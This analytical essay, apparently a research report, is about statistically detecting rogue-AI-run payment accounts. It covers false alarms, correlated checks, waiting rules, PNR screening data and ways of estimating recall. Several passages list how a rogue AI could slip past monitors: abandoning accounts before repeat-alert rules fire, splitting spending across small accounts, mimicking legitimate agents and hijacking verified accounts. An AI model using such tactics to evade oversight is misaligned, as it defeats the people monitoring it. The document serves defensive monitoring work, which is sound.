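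The calculation assumes that the two checks are conditionally independent. This means that among legitimate accounts, a false alarm from the first check doesn't make one from the second more likely, and among rogue accounts, being caught by one check doesn't change the chance of being caught by the other.

If both checks react to the same oddities, so that the second wrongly confirms 10% of the first one's false alarms, about 1,000 false alerts remain instead of 10, and precision falls to 0.8%. The second check may still flag only 1 in 1,000 legitimate accounts overall, so its supplier could truthfully advertise that rate. The correlation between the two checks' false alarms would be only about 0.1, which most researchers would call weak.

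Hard negatives can easily cause this much overlap. Suppose that 10,000 legitimate accounts rent computers in sudden bursts, and that each check flags 30% of these accounts and 0.07% of ordinary ones. Each check then has an overall false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. Even if the checks are independent within each group, about 900 bursty accounts will be flagged by both checks, compared with only about 5 ordinary ones.

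The number to ask a supplier for is therefore the share of the first check's false alarms that the second check confirms. For half of the final alerts to be true, that share must be no more than about 8 in 10,000. If a developer ran the second check on 3,000 false alarms and it confirmed none, the developer could show by the rule of three that the share is below 1 in 1,000. Collecting that many false alarms still means running the first check on about 3 million clean accounts, but the second check, which may be slow and expensive, has to examine only 3,000.

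Two models trained on the same payment records are unlikely to be independent checks, and the same is true of a payment model and a language model that reads those records. Checks are closer to independent when they use evidence that different organisations recorded for different reasons. A bank knows what an account bought, the company hosting the agent knows what software was running, and the model's developer may know where copies of the model are supposed to be. A customer who rented 50 servers for a weekend project can usually say so, which would clear many of the bursty accounts.

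But a rogue AI that opened an account under an invented name would answer the bank's question itself, so asking the owner might have a low false-positive rate but also low recall. The hosting company's records would be harder to fake. Suspicious signs in separate organisations' records can still share an innocent cause. For example, a start-up that experiments with unusual agents may have strange spending, a thin company history and an obscure host.

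Each extra check also misses some rogue accounts. Two independent checks with 90% recall each catch 81% of them, three catch 73%, and ten catch 35%.

### Waiting for an alert to repeat

The company could run the same check again later instead of buying a different one. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a paper published by the operations research society INFORMS, studied this for computer networks. Hackers are so rare among users that acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies, under which the operator waits a calculated time after a signal before acting.

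The paper uses stochastic dynamic programming, a method for planning a series of decisions under uncertainty, to find the optimal wait before acting. Because this rule is hard to use in many situations, the paper also derives a simpler "myopic" rule. In simulations, the myopic rule performed much like the optimal one and better than other rules companies often use, including "m-strike" policies, which act after a set number of signals. Real users may not fit the model as well as the simulated ones did.

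An m-strike policy, under which the company acts only on accounts flagged m days in a row, is the easiest to work out by hand. Suppose a detector scores every account daily, each day flagging 80% of the rogue accounts and 1 in 1,000 of the legitimate ones, and that each day's result is independent of the others.

| Rule | False alerts per day | False alerts per year | Average time to catch a rogue account |
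|---|---|---|---|
| One alert | 10,000 | 3.65 million | 1.3 days |
| Alerts two days running | 10 | 3,650 | 2.8 days |
| Alerts three days running | 0.01 | 4 | 4.8 days |

Waiting an extra three and a half days would reduce false alerts by much less than the theoretical factor of a million, because the same accounts would probably trigger them again.

If a legitimate account flagged on one day always has a 10% chance of being flagged again the next, the three-day rule produces 100 false alerts a day instead of 0.01. To get back to 0.01, the company would have to require alerts on seven days in a row, and a rogue account would take about 19 days on average to meet that requirement. If the same legitimate accounts set off the detector every day, requiring more days of alerts would not reduce the number of false alerts.

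Waiting makes sense only if a rogue account keeps looking suspicious and can do little harm in the meantime. A rogue AI might spend all its money in an hour, or move it to an exchange that the company can't see. It might also abandon each account after two days, and then the three-day rule would never catch it. The company could limit an account's spending during the wait, which would do less damage than freezing the account. But if the limit applied from the first alert, it would affect 10,000 legitimate accounts a day.

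### Searching fewer accounts

Suppose the company can rule out 95% of accounts while losing only one of the ten rogue ones. That leaves 500,000 accounts, of which 9 are rogue, so the base rate is 18 times higher, at about 1 in 56,000. A detector with 80% recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would then raise about 7 true alerts and 5 false ones. Precision would be 59%, compared with 7.4% in a search of all the accounts, although overall recall would fall from 80% to 72%.

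Ruling out accounts is itself a test, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, so it depends on the same assumption as a second check. The company would presumably keep the most unusual-looking accounts, which are also the most likely to cause false alarms. If all 100 of the detector's false alerts came from the 500,000 remaining accounts, narrowing the search would remove none of them. Precision would fall slightly, to 6.7%, because the company would also have ruled out a rogue account.

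A company can narrow the search by checking only accounts that spend more than a set amount. An account that spends a few cents a day can't pay for many servers, and most of the agent payments that researchers have counted on blockchains are tiny. A rogue AI could spread its spending over many small accounts, much as criminals split cash deposits to stay under a reporting limit. But it would then have to open and fund more accounts, which would give the company more chances to notice a connection between them.

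Sorting accounts into risk tiers is safer than dropping the low-risk ones. The company could use a very strict threshold for the 9.5 million accounts it considers low-risk. If this threshold had a false-positive rate of one in ten million and a recall of 40%, it would add about one false alert per search and have a 40% chance of catching the rogue account that the narrower search leaves out. The company would then be searching every tier, so a rogue AI could not be sure of escaping detection in any of them.

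The company might instead exclude accounts whose operators have proved who they are and accepted responsibility for their agents. Suppose that 95% of legitimate accounts have verified operators. If only one of the ten rogue accounts has a verified operator, excluding verified accounts raises the base rate among the remaining accounts 18-fold, the same gain as above. If five of the ten do, the base rate rises tenfold, and the search can find at most five rogue accounts. If rogue accounts are verified as often as legitimate ones, the base rate doesn't change, and the company excludes an average of 9.5 of the ten rogue accounts.

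A verified operator's agent can start pursuing a goal of its own, even though the operator's identity documents are genuine. Verification is probably better at keeping out an AI that invents a customer than one that takes over a real customer's account. It also gives the company somebody to contact about an alert, which may be more useful than narrowing the search.

Checking for permission does not help find rogue AI in the running example, because every account has permission, including the ten that rogue AI runs. Permission therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1. The check can still remove agents that were never allowed to use an account, as American banks have been trying to do, but that is a different task from finding rogue AI among permitted accounts.

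A company can combine these methods by running the two checks described earlier on only the 500,000 accounts. If the checks' errors are independent of each other and of which accounts are searched, about 7 true alerts and less than one false alert remain. If the second check instead confirms 10% of the first check's false alarms, 50 false alerts remain and precision is 13%. If, in addition, all the false alarms that the first check would raise in a full search fall among the 500,000 accounts, 1,000 false alerts remain and precision falls back below 1%.

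### Starting from a lead

The narrowest search starts with a person or account already under suspicion. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), Jeff Jonas, an IBM scientist who worked on software for analysing identities, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute argued that this is the way to find terrorists in data, and that searching a whole population for suspicious patterns wastes investigators' time.

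Their main example is the attacks of 11 September 2001. In January 2000, the CIA watched the future hijackers Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar at a meeting of terrorists in Malaysia. Both later lived in San Diego under their own names, and al-Hazmi was in the phone book. When the FBI began looking for al-Mihdhar in August 2001, it gave the job to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead and had 30 days to open a case. The hijackers shared addresses, phone numbers, a credit card and a frequent-flyer account, so finding those two could have led to others.

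Jonas and Harper gave two reasons why searching for patterns would not work as well. Companies that look for card fraud have thousands of examples a year to learn from, but there are only one or two major terrorist attacks every few years, and each is different. Terrorists are also so rare that a test with 99% accuracy would flag about 3 million of the nearly 300 million Americans, almost all of them innocent. They thought looking for anything unusual would be no better, because terrorists could defeat it by acting normally.

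Jonas and Harper also described a search by Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint. After the September 11 attacks, he looked through the company's records for people with characteristics he associated with terrorism, including their ethnicity and religion. He identified 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats, and five of them were hijackers. Jonas and Harper called this a false-positive rate of more than 99%.

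Asher's list included 5 of the 19 September 11 hijackers, a recall of 26%. If the list came from a population of 300 million, its false-positive rate was about 4 in a million. These figures give a likelihood ratio of about 66,000, far higher than that of any AI detector in the earlier table. Yet only one person in 240 on the list was a hijacker, so more than 99% of the alerts were false. The other people on the list had come under suspicion partly for being Muslim. Asher also made the list when everyone knew who the hijackers were and how they had operated, so it is very weak evidence that he could have found them beforehand.

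Kim Taipale, the head of a technology policy centre, replied a month later in testimony to the US Senate, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (Taipale, 2007). Taipale accepted that a classifier with 99.9% accuracy, looking for 3,000 terrorists among 300 million people, would produce about 100 false positives for every true one, but objected that nobody would build a system that way. Real systems start with a group in which the target is more common, screen it in several stages, and collect more data only on those who remain.

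In Taipale's example, a second independent classifier with the same accuracy would cut the false positives from 300,000 to 300, and 91% of the remaining alerts would be true. If the second classifier wrongly confirmed 10% of the first one's false positives, 30,000 would remain and 9% of alerts would be true. Taipale cited research in which a model of such a system greatly reduced false positives and missed almost nobody, but acknowledged that it needed testing in the real world.

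Taipale argued that although attacks are rare, the steps leading up to them are not, so there are plenty of examples of identity theft, front companies and suspicious money transfers to learn from. A separate model could look for each step, and an investigator could combine the results. Taipale added that people who try to avoid detection may give themselves away. During the conflict with the IRA, for example, British forces would set up a roadblock and then watch the side roads for drivers trying to get round it.

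A multi-stage system can also find people that an earlier stage cleared, because once it identifies one member of a group, investigators can follow that member's connections to the others. This could work well for rogue AI if a single system ran all ten accounts and moved money between them, but not if ten unrelated systems ran one account each, since there would be no connections to follow.

Jonas and Harper disagree with Taipale less than their language suggests. They allowed that pattern searches might be useful in data already known to contain many real targets, and Taipale's best example of a useful pattern, a frequent-flyer number shared with a suspected terrorist, starts with a suspect. Taipale is right that simple calculations about one classifier don't rule out a staged search. But Jonas and Harper's point about examples is harder to answer for rogue AI, because the many examples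 from identity theft and money transfers are of ordinary crime, and models trained on them would mostly find ordinary criminals.

For rogue AI, a lead might come from a developer that finds a copy of its model missing, or from a hosting company that finds an agent nobody admits to running. Suppose the lead points to a host with 2,000 agent accounts, with an even chance that one of them is rogue. The base rate is then 1 in 4,000, which is 250 times higher than in the running example. A detector with 80% recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would raise two false alerts on average and have a 40% chance of raising a true one. About one alert in six would be true, compared with one in 1,250 in a search of all the accounts. Investigators could also check all 2,000 accounts by hand.

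A search that starts from a lead can only find what is connected to that lead. If a rogue AI escaped without anybody noticing, there would be no lead, and a search of the whole population would be most useful then.

### Air passengers in Europe

European police have run a two-stage search on a very large population for years. Under a 2016 EU law, airlines send a police unit in each country their passenger name records (PNR), the details collected when somebody books a flight. Software compares the records with databases of wanted people and objects, and with patterns meant to pick out unknown suspects. Officers check each match by hand before passing it on.

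Agence Europe's *Sophie in't Veld asks Commission about possible malfunctions in German air passenger* (2019) reports that Germany's air passenger screening produced more than 90,000 matches from 1.2 million data points between August 2018 and March 2019. Manual checks ruled out 99.7% of the matches, leaving 277. *EU PNR Directive Germany stored and processed 63 million passengers* (2022) reports that the share of matches officers discarded fell from about 98% in 2019 to 93% in 2020 and 88% in 2021. Similar spellings of names and missing dates of birth caused many of the false matches.

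Across the EU, software flagged 0.59% of passengers in 2019 and officers forwarded 0.11%, according to statistics cited by the European Data Protection Board. The European Commission took these figures to mean that the systems were well targeted, but flagging 0.59% of accounts in the running example would produce 59,000 alerts.

A Belgian human rights group challenged the law in case C-817/19, and the EU's highest court, the CJEU, had to decide whether so many errors made it unlawful. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the court noted that at least five out of six people the software identified in 2018 and 2019 were wrong matches. It held that these errors limited the system's suitability but did not make it unsuitable, because the system had already helped to identify dangerous passengers. The court found that suitability depended mainly on whether the manual check worked properly.

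The court therefore set conditions for both stages. Police may compare passengers only with databases of people or objects that are wanted or under alert, and the patterns must take account of innocent explanations as well as suspicious ones. Officers need clear, objective criteria for their review, and no authority may make a decision that seriously affects someone based only on the automatic match. The court also ruled out machine-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review. An officer can't properly check a match if nobody can tell why the program flagged the passenger.

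The campaign group EDRi argued in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) that the automated analysis is unsuitable because it is wrong five times out of six. That error share alone doesn't settle the question, since banks have a higher one and a quick manual check is a minor inconvenience for the passenger. But the court's answer relies on officers catching the mistakes, and the published error share doesn't measure how many mistakes they fail to catch or how many suspects the software missed.

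Later German figures come from three answers the Bundesregierung gave to parliament: *Aktueller Stand der Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland und in der Europäischen Union* (2024), *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026). Frequent flyers are counted more than once.

| Year | Passengers | Automatic matches | Confirmed by hand | Share confirmed | Wanted people found |
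|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 125.7 million | 383,778 | 68,856 | 18% | 9,800 |
| 2024 | 153.7 million | 214,240 | 89,982 | 42% | 10,426 |
| 2025 | 176.9 million | 247,042 | 100,406 | 41% | 12,819 |

At least part of the jump in 2024 comes from a change in counting. Until 2023 the government counted every match, but it now groups several matches for the same passenger and flight into one case. The confirmed cases are also a weak measure of success, because the government doesn't know what came of the 76,204 in 2025 that concerned wanted objects, a category that includes travel documents. Police found 12,819 wanted people that year, about one for every 19 automatic matches, and 1,556 of them were wanted for arrest.

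In 2025 the software wrongly flagged about one passenger in 1,200, if the officers' decisions were right. A detector with that false-positive rate would have a precision of about 0.1% in the running example. The German system's precision was 41% because its targets are nearly 600 times as common as rogue accounts, with about one passenger in 1,800 leading to a confirmed match.

The manual check also has an advantage that a search for rogue AI would lack. When the software confuses two people with similar names, an officer can compare their dates of birth or passport numbers. These details are mostly unrelated to the similarity of the names, so the second check is nearly independent of the first. It works because the police already know who they are looking for, as Jonas and Harper recommended.

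The patterns are a closer parallel, since they are meant to find people who are not on any list. In October 2025 the police were using 83 of them. Over that year they produced only 4,615 of the 247,042 automatic matches, or about one for every 38,000 passengers. Even if all of these were false, the false-positive rate would be about 2.6 in 100,000, which is close to what a search for rogue accounts would need to match the banks' 4%. So a pattern search can cover a large population without producing an unmanageable number of alerts. But the government's answers don't separate the confirmed pattern matches from the rest, so we can't tell whether the 83 patterns found many criminals or almost none.

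## What alert totals and the absence of confirmed cases can show

A company searching for rogue AI would start with a count of alerts and no confirmed cases. If the count were unusually high, the company might infer that rogue accounts exist, even if it couldn't tell which ones they are. If it investigated every alert and confirmed none, it might conclude that there are few rogue accounts. Both inferences are valid in principle, but they depend on error rates that the company would know only roughly.

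### From an alert rate to a base rate

Epidemiologists face this problem when they survey a disease with an imperfect test. They often use a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive in a few lines. Let a be the alert rate, the share of all accounts that the detector flags. It combines the true alerts and the false ones:

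a = pr + (1 − p)f

Solving for the base rate p gives:

p = (a − f) / (r − f)

The numerator is the number of alerts beyond what legitimate accounts alone would produce. In the running example, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 raises about 1,008 alerts. Subtracting the 1,000 expected false alerts leaves 8, and dividing by 0.8 gives ten rogue accounts, without anyone having to review the alerts.

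Edwards and colleagues apply the formula to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. In an earlier study of people whose HIV status was known, the same test gave a false positive for one of 32 uninfected people. The formula lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no infections. About four-fifths of the variance comes from having tested only 32 uninfected people in the earlier study.

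A well-known dispute from the Covid-19 pandemic had the same cause. Researchers tested 3,330 people in Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, and 50 tested positive. The first version of the study estimated the test's false-positive rate from 371 samples known to be negative, three of which tested positive. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) recalculated the prevalence, and all but one of the confidence intervals included zero. Three errors in 371 are compatible with a false-positive rate above 2%, which is enough to produce all 50 positives. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) also found that zero prevalence was plausible. The study team later added 2,953 negative samples, which lowered the estimated false-positive rate to about 0.5%, or about 16 false positives among the 3,330 people.

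Those researchers were looking for a condition that might affect one person in a hundred. With rogue accounts at one in a million, the excess is far smaller relative to the errors.

### Chance and drift in the number of alerts

Even if the company knew f exactly, the number of false alerts would vary by chance. If accounts trigger them independently, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the expected number, or about 32 for 1,000 expected false alerts. The eight extra alerts from ten rogue accounts would be too few to distinguish from this variation. If the total were one standard deviation below average, the formula would give about minus 30 rogue accounts.

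Suppose the company treats a rise of two standard deviations, or 63 alerts, as a warning. It would take about 80 rogue accounts to raise the average by that much, and even then about half of searches would not trigger the warning. Chance alone would also trigger it in about one search in 44, or about eight times a year if the company searches daily.

An error in f can matter more than chance. If f rises by 10%, from 1 to 1.1 in 10,000, the alert total grows by 100, the same increase that 125 new rogue accounts would cause. The next table compares the effects of chance and of an error in f.

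| False-positive rate | False alerts | Standard deviation | Rogue accounts needed for a two-deviation rise | Rogue accounts that a 10% rise in f would imitate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 315 | 800 | 12,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 250 | 1,250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 80 | 125 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 25 | 12 |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 3 | 8 | 1 |

Ten rogue accounts would noticeably raise the alert total only in the last row. In that row, 8 of the 18 alerts would be true, so the company would learn more from reviewing the alerts than from their total.

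Chance variation shrinks with more data. If each day's false alerts were independent, a year of daily searches would reduce the standard deviation of the average daily total from 32 to less than 2, and eight extra alerts a day would be obvious. But drift in the false-alarm rate, f, doesn't average out. To notice ten rogue accounts, the company would have to know f to within 0.8%. Measuring f that precisely, with 95% confidence, would take about 62,500 false alarms, which would require about 625 million accounts known to be clean.

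The company could instead compare this month's alert total with last month's. That would reveal a change in the number of rogue accounts, but not rogue accounts that were present in both months, because both totals would include their alerts.

An alert total gives an upper limit on the number of rogue accounts even if f is unknown. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test*, on mass testing in Slovakia, treats every positive result as false to find the highest false-positive rate the test could have. The company can instead treat every alert as true and divide the total by recall. With 1,008 alerts, the limit is about 1,260 rogue accounts if recall is 80%, and about 100,000 if recall is 1%.

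### Why false alarms can rise together

Agents share models, software and sources of information, so a 10% shift in f is more plausible in a population of 10 million than it would be if the accounts behaved independently. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models.

A developer can therefore change how millions of accounts spend money by updating one model. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, observed such a change while testing shopping agents in a mock online store. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agents' choices shifted although the products stayed the same. One fitness watch's share of purchases fell by 25 percentage points, and the agents' slight preference for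 products in the bottom row became a clear preference for the top row. The choices made by Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, which had no such update, hardly changed between early August and late September 2025. The experiment measured product choices rather than payments, but a switch to different sellers and prices would show up in a bank's payment records.

Suppose that 3 million of the 10 million accounts run on one model, and an update to that model doubles their false-positive rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000. The monitor then raises 300 more false alerts, the same number of alerts that 375 more rogue accounts would add. A shopping season could also increase false alerts across every model, as agents buy more, from unfamiliar sellers, and at unusual hours.

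A few operators can also change alert totals. In the x402 payments that Ling and colleagues traced, the three wallets that paid almost only themselves added nearly 2 million payments a day when they started up in November 2025. At one false alert per 10,000 payments, that is about 196 more alerts a day. When the largest facilitator began charging a fee on 1 January 2026, daily payments fell by about 684,000. Alerts from a monitor that scored payments would have changed sharply both times, with no rogue AI involved.

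Experiments with other kinds of agents suggest how strongly copies of a model can err together. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had small open models bet on which of two answers was true. The correlation between agents' errors was about 0.68 when they used the same model and 0.40 when they used different ones. For N agents whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent forecasters is:

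N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten agents using the same model were worth only about 1.4 independent ones, and raising the number to 40 barely helped.

Using models from several developers may not solve the problem. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between price and true value. What remained was more strongly correlated between more capable models, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites research that found shared instructions also concentrate the actions of trading agents.

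These correlations are between agents given the same question or the same market, so they would be far too high for the false alarms of accounts doing unrelated tasks. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, adds that any measure of excess agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and tasks one compares. But with 10 million accounts, even a tiny correlation matters, because it multiplies the variance of the number of false alerts by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, the denominator in the formula above. If the false alarms of any two accounts have a correlation of one in a million, the variance is 11 times larger, and the standard deviation rises from 32 to 105. It would then take about 260 rogue accounts, not 80, to raise the number of alerts by two standard deviations. No test of a few thousand accounts could detect a correlation that small.

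The company could track totals separately for each model, so that an update to one would not obscure changes in the others. It could also compare this December with last December. But these corrections might also hide rogue accounts. Copies of a model share its faults, so rogue accounts might well appear just after an update, and an analyst who attributed every rise after an update to changed shopping habits would miss them.

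A batch of 1,000 rogue accounts would be harder to dismiss because it would add 800 alerts to the usual 1,000. Then 44% of all alerts would be true, so investigators who opened a dozen would probably find a rogue account if they could recognise it. Monitoring alert totals is therefore better for warning of a sudden large outbreak than for finding a handful of rogue accounts.

### When investigators confirm nothing

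Investigators who check every alert do not need to know f, because they rule out the false alarms one by one. Veterinary authorities do this when they try to show that a country is free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that they usually assume their surveillance produces no false positives, because they follow up each positive result until they can confirm it or rule it out.

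Suppose that there are K rogue accounts and the detector misses each one independently. The chance that it misses them all is:

(1 − r)^K

A search with a recall of 80% would miss a single rogue account 20% of the time and would miss both of two rogue accounts 4% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the company can therefore rule out two or more rogue accounts with 95% confidence. With a recall of 1%, the company could rule out only about 300 or more rogue accounts at the same confidence.

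Even when the detector flags a rogue account, the investigator who opens it may not recognise it, so the company should multiply the detector's recall by the chance that the investigator does. The next table uses two recognition rates from the visual-search experiments described earlier, 70% from the artificial baggage-screening task and 27% from the airport game with ultra-rare items.

| Detector's recall | Chance that the investigator recognises it | Combined recall | Smallest number of rogue accounts ruled out |
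|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 80% | 2 |
| 80% | 70% | 56% | 4 |
| 80% | 27% | 22% | 13 |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 29 |
| 10% | 27% | 2.7% | 110 |
| 1% | 100% | 1% | 299 |
| 1% | 27% | 0.27% | 1,109 |

When the combined recall is low, the limit is about 3 divided by that recall, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

How much the result should change someone's mind also depends on what they believed before. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, which tests a method on the elimination of wild polio in Nigeria, calculates the probability that infection in a region does not exceed a chosen level, given that surveillance has found none. Suppose the company initially thinks it equally likely that there are ten rogue accounts or none. After a search that confirms nothing, the probability of none rises from 50% to nearly 100% if the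 combined recall is 80%, to 92% if it is 22%, and to just over 52% if it is 1%.

More searching cannot bring certainty either. *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia*, an assessment of the sheep disease scrapie, notes that absolute proof of freedom from disease is impossible. Scrapie has a long incubation period and no test works on live animals, so EU law now recognises countries as having a "negligible risk" of scrapie instead of being free of it. A rogue AI that kept an account quiet for months would be similarly hard to rule out.

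The formula also assumes that the detector misses accounts independently. Ten copies of one model that spend money in the same way might all go undetected for the same reason. In the extreme case, a detector with 80% recall has an 80% chance of catching every copy and a 20% chance of catching none, however many there are. Because 20% is more than 5%, a search that finds nothing could not rule out even 1,000 rogue accounts with 95% confidence.

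A monitor may also raise no alerts because of how its designers connected its parts. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but a human reviewer confirmed 23 defects in them. The Rogan-Gladen formula can't correct such a result, because its estimate is zero or negative when there are no alerts. The language model that judged the conversations had often detected the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the final check ignored these notes and responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. A payment company could make the same mistake if its detector flagged a rogue account but the alert went to a queue that nobody read.

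### Estimating recall without known cases

All of these limits require an estimate of recall, but the company has no confirmed rogue accounts to measure it on. Its own staff or an outside team could run simulated rogue accounts without telling the reviewers. The share of these accounts that reviewers report is an estimate of the combined recall of the whole process, including any misses caused by alerts that nobody reads.

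This works only if real rogue accounts are as easy to catch as planted ones. Tests can perform differently in the field than in experiments. According to *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV*, a blood test for this cattle disease detected 83% of infections in experiments but only 59% in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria. Later trials in Serbia and North Macedonia found 75% to 80%. Veterinarians could resolve the discrepancy by testing more infected cattle, but developers of a monitor for rogue AI would have no field cases to test. A real rogue AI might also use a method that the designers of the planted accounts did not anticipate.

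A second way to estimate a monitor's recall is to use cases found by other means. If a developer finds that a copy of its model has been paying for servers, the company can check whether its monitor had flagged the account. The estimate is fair only if how the case was found is unrelated to how easily the monitor could catch it. The two are usually related, because conspicuous cases are easier for everyone to notice. The estimate is also very uncertain when there are only a few cases. If the monitor had flagged all three known cases, its recall could still be as low as 37%.

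The third approach, capture-recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches and marks some, releases them, and later checks what share of a second catch has marks. Two detectors can serve as the two catches. If the first finds n₁ rogue accounts, the second finds n₂, and m are in both groups, then:

total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

recall of the first detector ≈ m / n₂

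Zhang, Wang and Lei provide data for an example, although they don't make this calculation. Two people independently checked 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, including 8 that both identified. The formula gives a total of about 17 defective conversations, and recall of 89% for the first person and 53% for the second. Together they found 16, which suggests that they missed only one.

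That is probably too optimistic, because the formula requires the two searches to be independent, and two people reading the same transcripts are likely to overlook the same subtle defects. Suppose there are 100 rogue accounts, of which 50 behave conspicuously and 50 behave almost like ordinary customers. Each of two detectors catches 90% of the conspicuous ones and 10% of the others, so each finds 50. About 41 of these are the same, so the formula gives a total of 61 rogue accounts and a recall of 82% for each detector, when the true figures are 100 and 50%. Adding another 1,000 rogue accounts that neither detector could catch would not change the estimate.

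Capture-recapture also needs confirmed cases in both catches. If investigators have confirmed none, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and there are no outside cases to check either. Of the three methods, that leaves only planted accounts, whose results depend entirely on how well the designers anticipated what a rogue AI would do.

None of this helps against a rogue AI that spends exactly as legitimate agents do. Recall would then equal the false-positive rate, so the number of alerts would be the same however many of the accounts were rogue, and the Rogan-Gladen formula would divide by zero. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 and investigators who recognised every rogue account they examined, finding no confirmed cases would rule out only totals of about 30,000 or more such accounts.
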